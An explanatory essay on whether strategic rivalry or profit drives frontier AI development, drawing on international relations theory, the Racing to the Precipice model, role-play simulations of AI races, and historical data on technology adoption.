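# Power or profit: strategic rivalry as a driver of AI development

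## What does it mean to say that power, not profit, drives AI development?

Many people who follow artificial intelligence (AI) argue that states, companies and their leaders develop it as fast as they do because they fear a rival getting ahead. On this view, the hope of profit alone would not explain the pace of development or the choice of what to build. The alternative is the usual explanation for investment in any industry, that firms spend because they expect returns. The difference matters to anyone who wants to slow or steer the technology. A tax or a liability rule changes the returns a firm can expect, but it has much less effect on a government that thinks its security depends on staying ahead. Before slowing down, such a government would want to know what its rivals are doing.

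Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build these models. Governments fund some of the work, buy some of the results and set the rules.

The power motive is the wish to gain or keep a position of strength relative to a rival, even at a financial loss. The profit motive is the wish for financial return, regardless of what happens to anyone else's position. Most actors presumably have some of each, so the claim that power drives AI development is about the relative strength of the two motives.

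### Relative and absolute gains

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over a very similar distinction, between absolute gains (doing better than before) and relative gains (doing better than a rival). Suppose an agreement would make one country 10 billion dollars richer and its rival 30 billion richer. The first country's government would sign if it cared only about absolute gains, but it might refuse if it cared about relative gains, because its rival would gain 20 billion dollars more.

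A small formula shows how the two considerations can sit together in one decision. Call the actor's own gain V and the rival's gain W, and suppose the actor tries to get the highest value of

V + k(V − W)

where k is the weight the actor gives to its lead. With k at zero this is the pure profit motive. The second term stands for positional value: what an actor gains from being ahead of a rival, or loses from being behind, apart from money earned. In the example the agreement is worth 10 − 20k to the first country, which therefore signs if k is below one half and refuses if k is above it. The disagreement about AI is, roughly, a disagreement about the size of k.

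According to *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991), neoliberal institutionalists assume that states care mostly about absolute gains and so expect a good deal of cooperation, while structural realists assume that states care largely about relative gains and so expect conflict. The realist Kenneth Waltz, quoted in Open University teaching material, argued in 1979 that two states may turn down a bargain that would greatly enrich both, because each fears how the other will use its new strength.

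Few realists think k is large everywhere. The Open University's *China and the USA* describes the milder view many of them hold, that relative gains matter a great deal when a state faces a powerful and hostile rival and much less in its other dealings. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, examined contests in which "winning is more important than doing well" and found that the pursuit of relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters less and less as the number of competitors grows. If the AI contest is between Washington and Beijing, conditions favor the power motive about as much as they ever will. If it is among half a dozen companies and many governments, there is less reason to expect that motive to dominate, although Snidal was writing about states and his result applies to companies only by analogy.

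Not every motive involving money is a profit motive. The economist Jacob Viner wrote in 1948 that the mercantilists, the economic thinkers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, cared about how much money their country had compared with other countries, not about the absolute amount (reproduced in DBx 2018, on the blog Cafe Hayek). A minister who compares the revenue of domestic AI firms with that of Chinese ones is likewise motivated by national position, even though the comparison is in dollars.

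### States, firms and founders

States can seek power without wanting to dominate others. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. If each side builds up its military in response to the other, the result is an arms race, which can happen even when both governments want only safety.

AI lends itself to strategic rivalry for two reasons. It is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both military and civilian uses. For example, a model that can find flaws in a company's own software can also find them in an enemy's. Most writers also treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, spreads through most of the economy and improves over decades. A government therefore cannot easily tell what a rival intends from what the rival builds, because a data centre that runs office software looks much like one that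 runs military planning.

But being "ahead" is harder to define for AI than for warheads. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) criticise the simple view that whoever adopts AI soonest and most widely wins. They compare AI with industrialisation, which changed the sources of national power. Railways, for instance, benefited countries rich in the raw materials of steel. Similarly, AI systems that need a lot of data may favour authoritarian states, which already collect it on their own populations. The researchers also note that rapid adoption brings vulnerabilities and accident risks. If they are right, even a state intent on power could have good reason not to put everything into building the best model first.

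Firms are a harder case because companies compete in every market, and profit is enough to explain why. A company may rush out a product because the first seller will keep the customers. Even if its executives talk only about winning, the motive is still profit. A company has a power motive only if it values its lead apart from the money, for example if its board would accept a lower return over the whole life of an investment to stop someone else from controlling the technology.

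The motives of AI companies' founders need separate attention from those of the firms. The historian Michael Bess expected strong AI, roughly a machine with at least the general intelligence of a person, to "confer immense power" on whoever creates it. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) wanted humankind to refrain from building such machines unless someone could show them to be reliably stable and obedient, but he thought the logic of arms races would make that restraint hard to keep up. A founder may want the power Bess describes, or may only want to keep it from someone they distrust. Founders who control their companies can act on either wish even when the other shareholders would earn more from a different course.

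### The claim from Vinge to Suleyman

The argument that competition makes advanced AI unstoppable predates today's AI companies. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made it at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge thought no one could prevent this. He argued that even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it, the work would continue, because each advance in automation brings an advantage so compelling that outlawing these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

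Vinge listed economic, military and even artistic advantage together, so he was describing competition in general, with power as one part of it. He was also reasoning from incentives. The prohibitions he mentioned at this point in the essay come from fiction, and he gave no example of a real country that banned a technology and suffered for it. His conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody can get all the competitors to stop together.

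The most frequently quoted statement, and a very clear expression of positional value, came from the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. Speaking to students about AI on 1 September 2017, at the start of the school year, he said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) is the source for this wording, which came from the Russian state-funded outlet RT.

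Putin's claim that the leader in AI will rule the world is weaker evidence because of its setting. He was advising teenagers in a televised careers lesson in the Yaroslavl region, which the organisers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch online, and the claim committed no money to anything. AP's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world* (2017) adds that he called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how. His opening remarks, in the Kremlin's transcript *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), do not mention AI, but he did tell the pupils that they must outdo the country's competitors all over the world and that Russia needed new advances to maintain its sovereignty. The claim about ruling the world therefore fits how he was talking that day, and it shows that a national leader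 thought of AI in relative terms.

*The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023) gives a fuller account. Mustafa Suleyman, one of its two authors, co-founded the AI company DeepMind, which Google later bought, and now runs Microsoft's AI division. The book attributes the development of AI and synthetic biology to "geopolitical competition, massive financial rewards, and an open, distributed culture of research". According to SuperSummary's study guide, a later chapter has a longer list: national pride and strategic necessity, the arms race, open research, profit, the need to solve global problems such as food shortages and climate change, and ego, meaning scientists' and technologists' craving for recognition and glory.

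The book partly supports the view that rivalry makes AI inevitable. Suleyman argues that countries presume their rivals are already racing and thereby bring the race about, which is in effect a security dilemma. But he does not rank power above profit. According to SuperSummary, he calls profit "perhaps the most persistent, entrenched, dispersed incentive of all" and cites a forecast that AI will add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030. His claim about restraint is also narrower than Vinge's. Suleyman and Bhaskar find it hard to see states or corporations giving up these technologies unilaterally, which leaves open whether they might do so together.

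Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) question this point in their review of *The Coming Wave* for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. They accept that the logic of competition follows once decision-makers see the world as rival nation-states, but they reply that seeing it that way is "a choice we are free to make" and that governments could choose détente. This is a sound argument against strict inevitability but a weaker basis for predicting what states will do, since the reviewers themselves say that such cooperation would require states to give up some of their sovereignty, and they do not explain what would persuade them to.

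### Starting, speeding up and steering

People who say that rivalry drives AI development may mean one of several things. The strongest claim is that nobody would have started developing AI without a rival to fear. A more modest claim is that rivalry speeds up work that would have happened anyway. A third is that rivalry changes what developers build, so that the same money and time produce a different technology.

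Suleyman's own recollections count a little against the boldest claim. Suleyman and Bhaskar write that almost no one was talking seriously about AI in 2010, the year DeepMind began. If the field was as empty as he remembers, fear of another laboratory can hardly have motivated DeepMind's founding, though it may well have motivated the founding of some later companies.

China may be a case of rivalry speeding up AI development. In 2017 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in Wuzhen. Suleyman calls this China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, and SuperSummary says the Chinese government then announced a national strategy to lead the world in AI by 2030. This order of events suggests that the defeat prompted the strategy, but does not prove it. Governments rarely write national strategies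 in a few weeks, and the defeat may only have strengthened a decision that officials were already preparing. The shock also came from a company's game-playing program rather than a weapon.

Vinge also made an early argument that rivalry could change what gets built. He considered building rules into a superhuman machine to keep it safe, and concluded that rules strict enough to work would leave it clearly less able than a machine without them. Competitors would then favour the more dangerous design. Rivalry could have this effect without increasing total spending or speeding up development. It could also speed up development without changing the designs, so we can learn little about whether rivalry changes what gets built from evidence about how fast development moves.

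### Telling the motives apart

The trouble with all these claims is that seeking power and seeking profit usually lead to the same decisions. Revenue from chatbots pays for the next data centre, and a richer economy can support a larger army. A strong state can in turn open foreign markets to its firms or keep foreign competitors out of its own. Viner ran into the same problem with the mercantilists. Historians had long said that those writers valued wealth only as a means to power, and he complained that hardly anyone had checked.

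Asking the people involved does not help much in telling whether power or profit drives AI development. An executive who wants government support has reason to cite national security, and so does a minister who wants a domestic industry. The useful cases are those where seeking power and seeking profit would lead to different actions.

One is spending at an expected loss. Suppose a rival stands to win something worth 20, and an actor can prevent this by spending 5 that it will never get back. Doing nothing is worth −20k in the formula above, and spending is worth −5 − 5k. A pure profit-seeker, with k at zero, keeps the money, while any actor with k above one third spends it. This is a simple example of pre-emption, which means investing early to deny a rival the prize. The formal theory of races covers in more detail when pre-emption is worthwhile. Young companies often lose money for years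 because their investors expect large profits later, and such losses are not a sign of a power motive. Even an expected overall loss doesn't prove one, because a founder might also spend for glory or out of a sincere wish to cure disease.

Another sign of the power motive is the refusal of a profitable sale to a rival. A seller who cares only about returns refuses only if the buyer will use the goods to win away future customers worth more than the sale. Without that commercial danger, a refusal points to the power motive, but the motive may be the state's rather than the company's. Under export controls, which are government limits on selling goods abroad (here advanced AI chips and the machines that make them), the state blocks the sale and the company loses the revenue. A company that lobbies against the controls while its government tightens them is showing a profit motive.

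The last sign is that an actor stops building when its rival stops. A firm that builds AI for profit should carry on when a competitor leaves, because more customers are now available. An actor that was building only for fear of falling behind no longer has a reason to hurry, provided it can verify that the rival has stopped and will not secretly start again. Stopping at that point is good evidence of a defensive power motive. Carrying on is much weaker evidence of a profit motive, because a state or founder that wants to dominate would also carry on.

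## How does rivalry push states and firms to build what they would not build for profit?

Rivalry can lead states and firms to build unprofitable technology in two ways. The first is strategic choice, in which a government or company considers what a rival might do and decides that going without a technology would be worse than building it. The second is selection, which doesn't require anyone to make that calculation. Some states and firms adopt a useful technology for their own reasons, and the others weaken until they copy it or disappear, so every survivor eventually has it. An agreement can change a strategic choice by changing what each side expects of the other, but it does less against selection because anyone who stays outside the agreement gains on those inside it.

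### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. He argued that without a world government to protect them, states must rely on their own strength. An army strong enough to stop an invasion is often strong enough to start one, so when one state arms, its neighbours arm as well.

Robert Jervis worked out when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. One of his examples, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade and colonies. When Germany built a large navy before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained to the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain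 any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did intend to use its navy against Britain, but the British often forgot that their own ships could already cut off Germany's trade and colonies.

States can get into this trouble even if they all want the same thing. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a group of men can catch a stag if every man stays at his post. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer stag to rabbit, so nobody has a motive to betray the group. But each man will stay only if he expects the rest to stay, and he may suspect that someone has misunderstood the plan, can't resist a rabbit, or distrusts a third man. If he voices his suspicion, he gives the others a reason to doubt him.

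Jervis thought that states also face problems that the hunters do not. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors, so a rival has to worry about who will be in power in ten years. Countries that depend on imports also try to secure the supplies they would need in wartime, which Jervis says partly explains Japan's drive into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Fear of losing supplies can make a state build at a loss even if it does not want to be ahead. It may pay for a factory at home to make products it could buy more cheaply abroad, because the foreign supplier might one day refuse to sell. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) make this argument for AI by comparing it with air power, where a country that buys fighter aircraft but cannot design and build them will always depend on a foreign partner.

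Officials sometimes set out their reasoning almost as a game theorist would. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of March 1903 about a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built a line and Russia did not, Britain would gain "a considerable defensive advantage at considerable financial cost". If only Russia built one, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum concluded that Britain should build. It described the same kind of railway as defensive when British and offensive when Russian. It also left out the possibility that neither country would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

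### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two states are each deciding whether to build an AI system that costs 10. The system earns 8 for a state that builds alone, but only 6 for each state if both build, because they then compete for the same customers. A state therefore loses 2 if it builds alone and 4 if both build. A state that cared only about profit would not build, whatever the other did.

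Now add positional value, first with being ahead worth 9 and being behind worth minus 9, and then with being ahead worth only 1. The payoffs to one of the two states are:

| Outcome | Profit only | Ahead +9, behind −9 | Ahead +1, behind −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It builds alone | −2 | 7 | −1 |
| Both build | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Only the rival builds | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When being ahead is worth 9, each state does better by building, no matter what its rival does. If the rival holds back, building brings 7 instead of 0. If the rival builds, building brings −4 instead of −9. So both build, neither gets ahead, and each loses 4, although both would have had 0 if neither had built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than they could have been.

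When being ahead is worth only 1, a state that builds alone gets −1, which is less than the 0 it gets if both hold back. A state that is sure its rival will hold back now has no reason to build. But it will still build if it expects its rival to, because −4 is better than −9. Both building and both holding back are stable outcomes, and the states' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt after Rousseau's story.

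Both governments will hold back only if each is quite confident that the other will. Let p be the probability that the rival builds. The expected payoff is −4p − (1 − p) from building and −9p from holding back, so building is better when p is above one sixth. Even a government with almost no wish to be ahead will therefore build if it sees a 20 percent chance that its rival is building. If the loss from being behind were 5 instead of 9, the government would hold back unless it thought the rival more likely than not to build. If the loss were less than 4, it would hold back even if it were certain that the rival was building.

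These numbers are consistent with Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited, meaning the harm a state would suffer by holding back while its rival does not, drives the security dilemma more than anything else. He added that when this harm is small, a state can wait to see what its rival does before responding. For AI, much depends on whether a country that falls a year behind can catch up. If it can copy the leader's methods or buy similar models, being behind is unpleasant but survivable, and the country can wait. If a leading AI system can speed up the research that produces the next one, a small lead might grow until nobody can close it, and waiting looks reckless. Two governments with the same values could disagree about whether to race just because they disagree about whether a country that falls behind can catch up.

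American officials and scientists had a similar disagreement about the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme believed the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. They disagreed about how bad it would be to fall behind, which is the −9 in the example.

The kind of agreement that can work also depends on whether rivals want superiority or fear inferiority. The formula V + k(V − W), introduced earlier, doesn't capture this distinction because it weights a lead and a deficit of the same size equally. Good inspections may be enough if both sides mainly fear being behind. But if both want to be ahead, inspection alone doesn't help, because a state that learns its rival is holding back also learns that it could take the lead by building. The agreement then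 needs a penalty, which in the example would have to take away more than 7 from a state that builds alone.

Repetition can partly substitute for a penalty. Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma played once leaves only one rational choice, but that if two players expect to meet again indefinitely, the game comes to resemble the stag hunt, because each can punish the other later. This is less reassuring for AI if leaders believe that the first to reach some threshold wins permanently, because they then have little reason to care about later rounds.

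The example takes the 9s as given, and game theory does not explain where they come from. Jervis pointed out that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from their actual vulnerability. A strong arms industry that wants the spending makes restraint harder, while urgent needs at home make a state behave as though it had less to fear. Clancy and Naugle suggest that the values can change as a government's attention shifts. In their model, a country first invests in AI to fill its own shortages of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. If its leaders begin to judge their position by an adversary's relative AI power, an arms race might follow. This is a hypothesis, because the model is a diagram of causes and effects that has no data yet. The model includes long and unequal delays between noticing a shortage and adding capacity. Such delays would make Jervis's option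 of waiting less attractive, because a government that responds only after its rival has built may wait years for its own data centres.

For a company, some or all of the −9 may be lost revenue, in which case the same payoffs can describe a firm that cares only about profit.

### Selection without intention

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies the governance of AI, proposed in 2015 that competition can steer technology even if nobody intends the result. His idea, which he called military-economic adaptationism, holds that economic and military competition confines the joint development of society and technology to a fairly narrow set of paths.

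The argument is that societies differ in what they adopt, for religious or political reasons or by accident, and that some of what they adopt makes them richer or better at war. For instance, a ruler might improve the roads to please merchants, and his successors might discover that armies can use them too. Societies that gain strength this way conquer, buy out or outlast their neighbours, and others copy them to survive. After many rounds of this, the useful technology is everywhere, even if no leader wanted that result or understood why the roads mattered.

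Selection of this kind can explain why states keep technologies that never pay for themselves. A fleet may lose money every year, but if every country without one has lost its independence, only countries with fleets remain. A historian who looked only at the motives of admirals and ministers would then miss the main reason all the remaining countries have fleets, which is that the others did not survive as independent states.

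Dafoe limited the claim while partly defending technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term as a label for arguments they want to dismiss. He thought that determinists and their critics could both be right under different conditions, the most important being the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one laboratory over five years sees people arguing about designs and an outcome that could have been different, but would see much less room for choice when comparing continents over centuries.

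Competitive pressure to adopt a technology can be too small to notice within one politician's career yet overwhelming in the long run. Suppose two groups of states start with equal-sized economies, and one adopts a technology and grows by 3 percent a year while the other refuses it and grows by 2 percent. The adopters would account for about 51 percent of the total economy after five years, 73 percent after a century, and 95 percent after three centuries.

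For this mechanism to work, competition must also be harsh enough to punish those who refuse to build the technology. A state with strong allies or an ocean around it can refuse for longer. The technology must give an advantage that is large compared with the other things that make states rise and fall. Otherwise, selection will mostly favour states with good harvests and good generals.

Selection is difficult to apply to AI because the boom in frontier AI has lasted only a few years, far too short a time for slow-growing countries to fade away. If selection is already at work, it must act through something quicker, such as investors and researchers leaving a cautious company for a faster one, or a board replacing a cautious chief executive. These mechanisms are plausible, and they would explain why individual doubts among AI researchers have so little effect on the industry. But markets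 ordinarily remove companies that lose money, so a company that built at a permanent loss for the sake of power would risk failing unless its investors or a government kept funding it. Selection therefore explains unprofitable building by states much better than by firms.

Dafoe's theory also does not separate power from profit, because it combines military and economic competition. Evidence that competition spreads technology would therefore fit either motive. Learning which matters more would require cases where military competition was strong and commercial competition weak, or the reverse. The statistical studies of past state rivalries are useful partly for this reason.

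The main objection comes from constructivists, the historians and sociologists who hold that people's interests, values and institutions shape technology. They argue that competition doesn't simply reveal which machines are useful, because somebody has to decide what a machine is for and what counts as working well. Often several designs would have done the job, but once one has won, it is easy to tell the story as if it had to win. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians are prone to this mistake, often without noticing, because their field has mostly ignored the debate about determinism. That weakens some of the support for Dafoe, since much of what anyone knows about technology and the survival of states comes from military history.

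The essay *No True Scotland* disputes the same point with examples of premodern societies that took surprisingly different technological paths. It concludes that the workable paths are "broader and more numerous than we'd naively assume", but acknowledges the objection that such old cases may reveal little about the modern era. That objection is serious here because many premodern societies had little contact, and so little competition, with each other, and Dafoe's theory would lead us to expect such societies to diverge. Strong evidence against his theory would be a modern state that refused an important military technology for decades, under threat, and did well.

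Dafoe responded to constructivism by treating both his own theory and constructivist theories as special cases of a more general one, sociotechnical selectionism. In this theory, many forces select among technologies, including military and economic competition, law, taste and the influence of particular groups. This is a fair description of how technologies spread, but it is so broad that it risks explaining every outcome after the fact. If a technology spreads, one can say that competition was strong, and if it does not, that something else was stronger. The theory makes a prediction only if someone can measure how strong the competition is before looking at the result.

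### Racing to the Precipice

Rivalry can affect how carefully states and firms build, as well as whether they build at all. Vernor Vinge suggested this in 1993 when he argued that competitors would favour machines with fewer safety rules. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, turned a version of this worry into a mathematical model.

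In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking, so when µ is large, a team gains very little by skipping precautions.

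Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was. In this version all the teams choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works only with probability s. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ. The cost is that the team has become more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have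 won anyway, which comes to ε/n. The team goes on cutting safety until the gain and the cost are equal:

s = µ / (en)

If µ is larger than en, the team doesn't cut safety. With µ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. More teams raise the risk because a team's own carelessness harms it only when it wins, and it wins less often against more competitors.

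More information usually also increases the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can be careful while weak teams take risks. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With e at 1, a leader whose capability is 0.3 above the runner-up's chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to lower its own safety level and overtake it.

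The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ at 1, give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In all three versions of the model, less enmity means less danger, and so does a higher µ. The other results hold only under some conditions. More teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and a little over 1 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own also depends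 on µ and e, as the last two columns of the table show.

All of these results depend on strong assumptions, including that there is a single winner, that only the winner's safety matters, and that every bit of safety slows development. In a discussion titled *ai arms race* on the web forum LessWrong, a reader objected that AI systems may need some safety to be useful in the real world. Customers do not want a product that ignores their instructions, and the same research may make a model both more reliable and more capable. Where that is true, competition encourages safety and these results don't apply. They are most convincing for precautions that don't improve the product, such as waiting three months for outside testers to finish.

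The result about information is compatible with the stag hunt because the two games concern different kinds of information. In the stag hunt, a state learns what its rival is doing, and holds back if its rival does. In the model, teams learn how capable they and their rivals are, and become more reckless when they learn that the race is close. Real inspections would probably reveal both kinds of information at once. Armstrong and colleagues warned that keeping capabilities secret could make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

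The enmity in the model could come from a desire for power or for profit. Even a company that wants only money would have some enmity, because it earns nothing from a rival's success. If a start-up expects to go bankrupt unless it wins, its e is close to 1 without any hostility or political ambition. The model therefore shows that rivalry of either kind can make AI more dangerous, but not which kind is responsible. Because the teams can't stay out of the race and pay nothing to enter it, the model also doesn't address whether anyone would build at a loss.

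### Role-playing the race

Researchers cannot rerun the real competition, so some have had people act it out. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games of an exercise called Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total.

The players form four teams, two representing the United States and China and two representing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among the AI technologies on a fixed "tree". Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have done, and they can keep some moves secret. A facilitator then works out the results, using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength.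 The final technology on the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

In the games, the companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent a lot of time telling governments that safety was important, but often neglected it themselves until the last moment. The American companies tended to side with the American government and the Chinese company with the Chinese government, forming two blocs. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Similarly, in Clancy and Naugle's diagram, a state in an arms race has a reason to damage its adversary's data centres, power and water as well as to expand its own.

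Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare, and usually at least one important party cheated. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the choice of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever waited. Some players did agree to pause before anyone had reached that level, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that these games often ended better. The timing of a pause may therefore matter a good deal, because a team about to deploy gives up far more by waiting than a team that is still several turns away.

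The games also cast some doubt on the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* that there is a single winner. Often more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. Each of those teams then had to pass its own safety check, and one failure was enough to give everyone a bad ending, so with several winners the danger comes from the least careful of them.

The 43 games are much weaker evidence than 43 experiments would be. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened when players tried something unexpected, and afterwards wrote up what they remembered. Written forms exist for only 17 of the games. The facilitators also learned from each other along the way, so their impressions are not independent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all of this and describe the game as mainly a teaching tool.

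The game's design encourages racing. Teams have victory conditions, and the technology tree leads up to a prize. The designers deliberately made progress fast and set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Nobody ran a comparison without victory conditions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the racing came from the situation and how much from the rules. Players on the last turn also have no future dealings to protect and nothing real to lose, so they may sensibly prefer an exciting finish to a cautious one.

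The players are also unlike the people whose decisions they imitate. Most were young, well-educated Europeans or North Americans, many of them already working on AI or training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as serious about safety as the American one, but this is better evidence of how such players imagine Chinese leaders than of how those leaders behave. Still, the players' backgrounds make one result harder to dismiss. Many knew about the dangers of AI, and some worked on reducing them for a living, yet they deployed anyway when they were close to winning. That suggests that concern about safety is not enough to stop people from racing once they have a goal and a rival, even when the rival is in the same room.

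## Did rivalry between states speed up technology in the past?

Theory and role-play leave open whether technology advances faster when states have more to fear from one another. History can help answer this question because states have competed for centuries.

### Two centuries of adoption

The broadest evidence comes from *Technological Change and the International System*, by Helen Milner, a political scientist at Princeton University, and Sondre Solstad, a data journalist at *The Economist*. They used data on twenty technologies in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years to study why many countries take up many new technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others.

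Milner and Solstad argue that established industries that lose from new technology lobby governments to block newcomers, which governments can do through monopolies, import restrictions or strict safety rules. A government that feels safe has little reason to refuse. But if it may soon face a stronger rival, protecting old industries becomes dangerous, because it leaves the country poorer and worse armed. Milner and Solstad quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up: "Either we do it, or we shall go under."

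Their mathematical model shows why the balance of power should matter. A country gets into a dispute with probability p, and its opponent's strength is equally likely to fall anywhere between −γ and γ. If the two sides differ greatly in strength, the weaker one backs down, and slightly better technology would not have changed that. If they are close, slightly better technology might decide the matter. The security benefit of a little more technology is therefore proportional to p/γ, so halving the spread in strength between states doubles the benefit.

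To measure how unevenly states share power, Milner and Solstad used an existing index. It starts from each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel production, and energy use. If π is a state's average share of these six things and there are n states, then

concentration = √[(sum of all π² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

The index is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything. Four states with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent would give an index of 0.6. The actual index moved between 0.22 and 0.42 over the two centuries. They measured technology by the yearly growth in the number of telephones, tractors, kilometres of railway and other such units per head, which gave them more than 90,000 observations. They dropped each technology once its use began to decline in the leading country, so that a country would not appear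 technologically backward for sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived.

Technology spread faster when power was less concentrated. A fall of one standard deviation in the concentration index, from 0.28 to 0.24, is associated with adoption growing by 5.6 percent a year instead of 4.26 percent. After ten years, a country would have over 70 percent more of a technology per head, instead of roughly 50 percent more. Milner and Solstad estimated smaller effects for war, civil war and a typical shift towards democracy.

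The index explains worldwide waves of adoption much better than adoption in individual countries. Across 188 yearly world averages, the index and two alternative measures of concentration each account for between about 20 and 50 percent of the variation. For individual countries and technologies, the index and all the other variables together account for only about 9 percent. A link found in world averages is also more likely to be a coincidence, because other things, including democracy, changed slowly over the same two centuries. When Milner and Solstad allowed for the spread of democracy, their estimate of the effect fell by about a third.

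Milner and Solstad also tested the order of events, because new technology might even out power between states rather than the reverse. They used a Granger test, which checks whether the past values of one series help to predict another beyond what the second series' own past predicts. Past concentration of power helped to predict adoption, whether they looked back one year or four, but past adoption did not help to predict concentration. This counts against the simplest version of reverse causation, but it cannot rule out a third factor that changed first and affected both. Milner and Solstad expect concentration and adoption to influence each other in the long run.

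Milner and Solstad measured the relationship without televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign enemy. If security drives adoption, the relationship should be stronger without them, and it was, by about 20 percent. Other comparisons in their *Online Appendix* fit this explanation less well. Leaving out railways weakened the relationship, as one would expect of a technology that moves armies. But leaving out the other forms of transport strengthened it by almost 40 percent, even though these include ships, aircraft and trucks, which are also useful in war. It is therefore hard to tell from these comparisons whether governments sped up adoption for security or for trade.

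The study is also limited as evidence about frontier AI because it measures adoption, while the argument about AI is mostly about invention. In 1995 the seven largest industrial economies did about 84 percent of the world's research and development, and nearly every other country imported most of its new technology. Milner and Solstad found no link between dispersed power and when the twenty technologies were invented. Their estimated effect is also smaller for major powers, which do most of the inventing, than for minor powers. The estimate for major powers is so imprecise that the true effect could be slight or could be larger than for minor powers.

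Milner and Solstad think their theory fits less well for cutting-edge technology, such as the equipment behind the machines that make computer chips. A few strong states can agree to keep such technology to themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Most of the technologies in their study were easier to buy.

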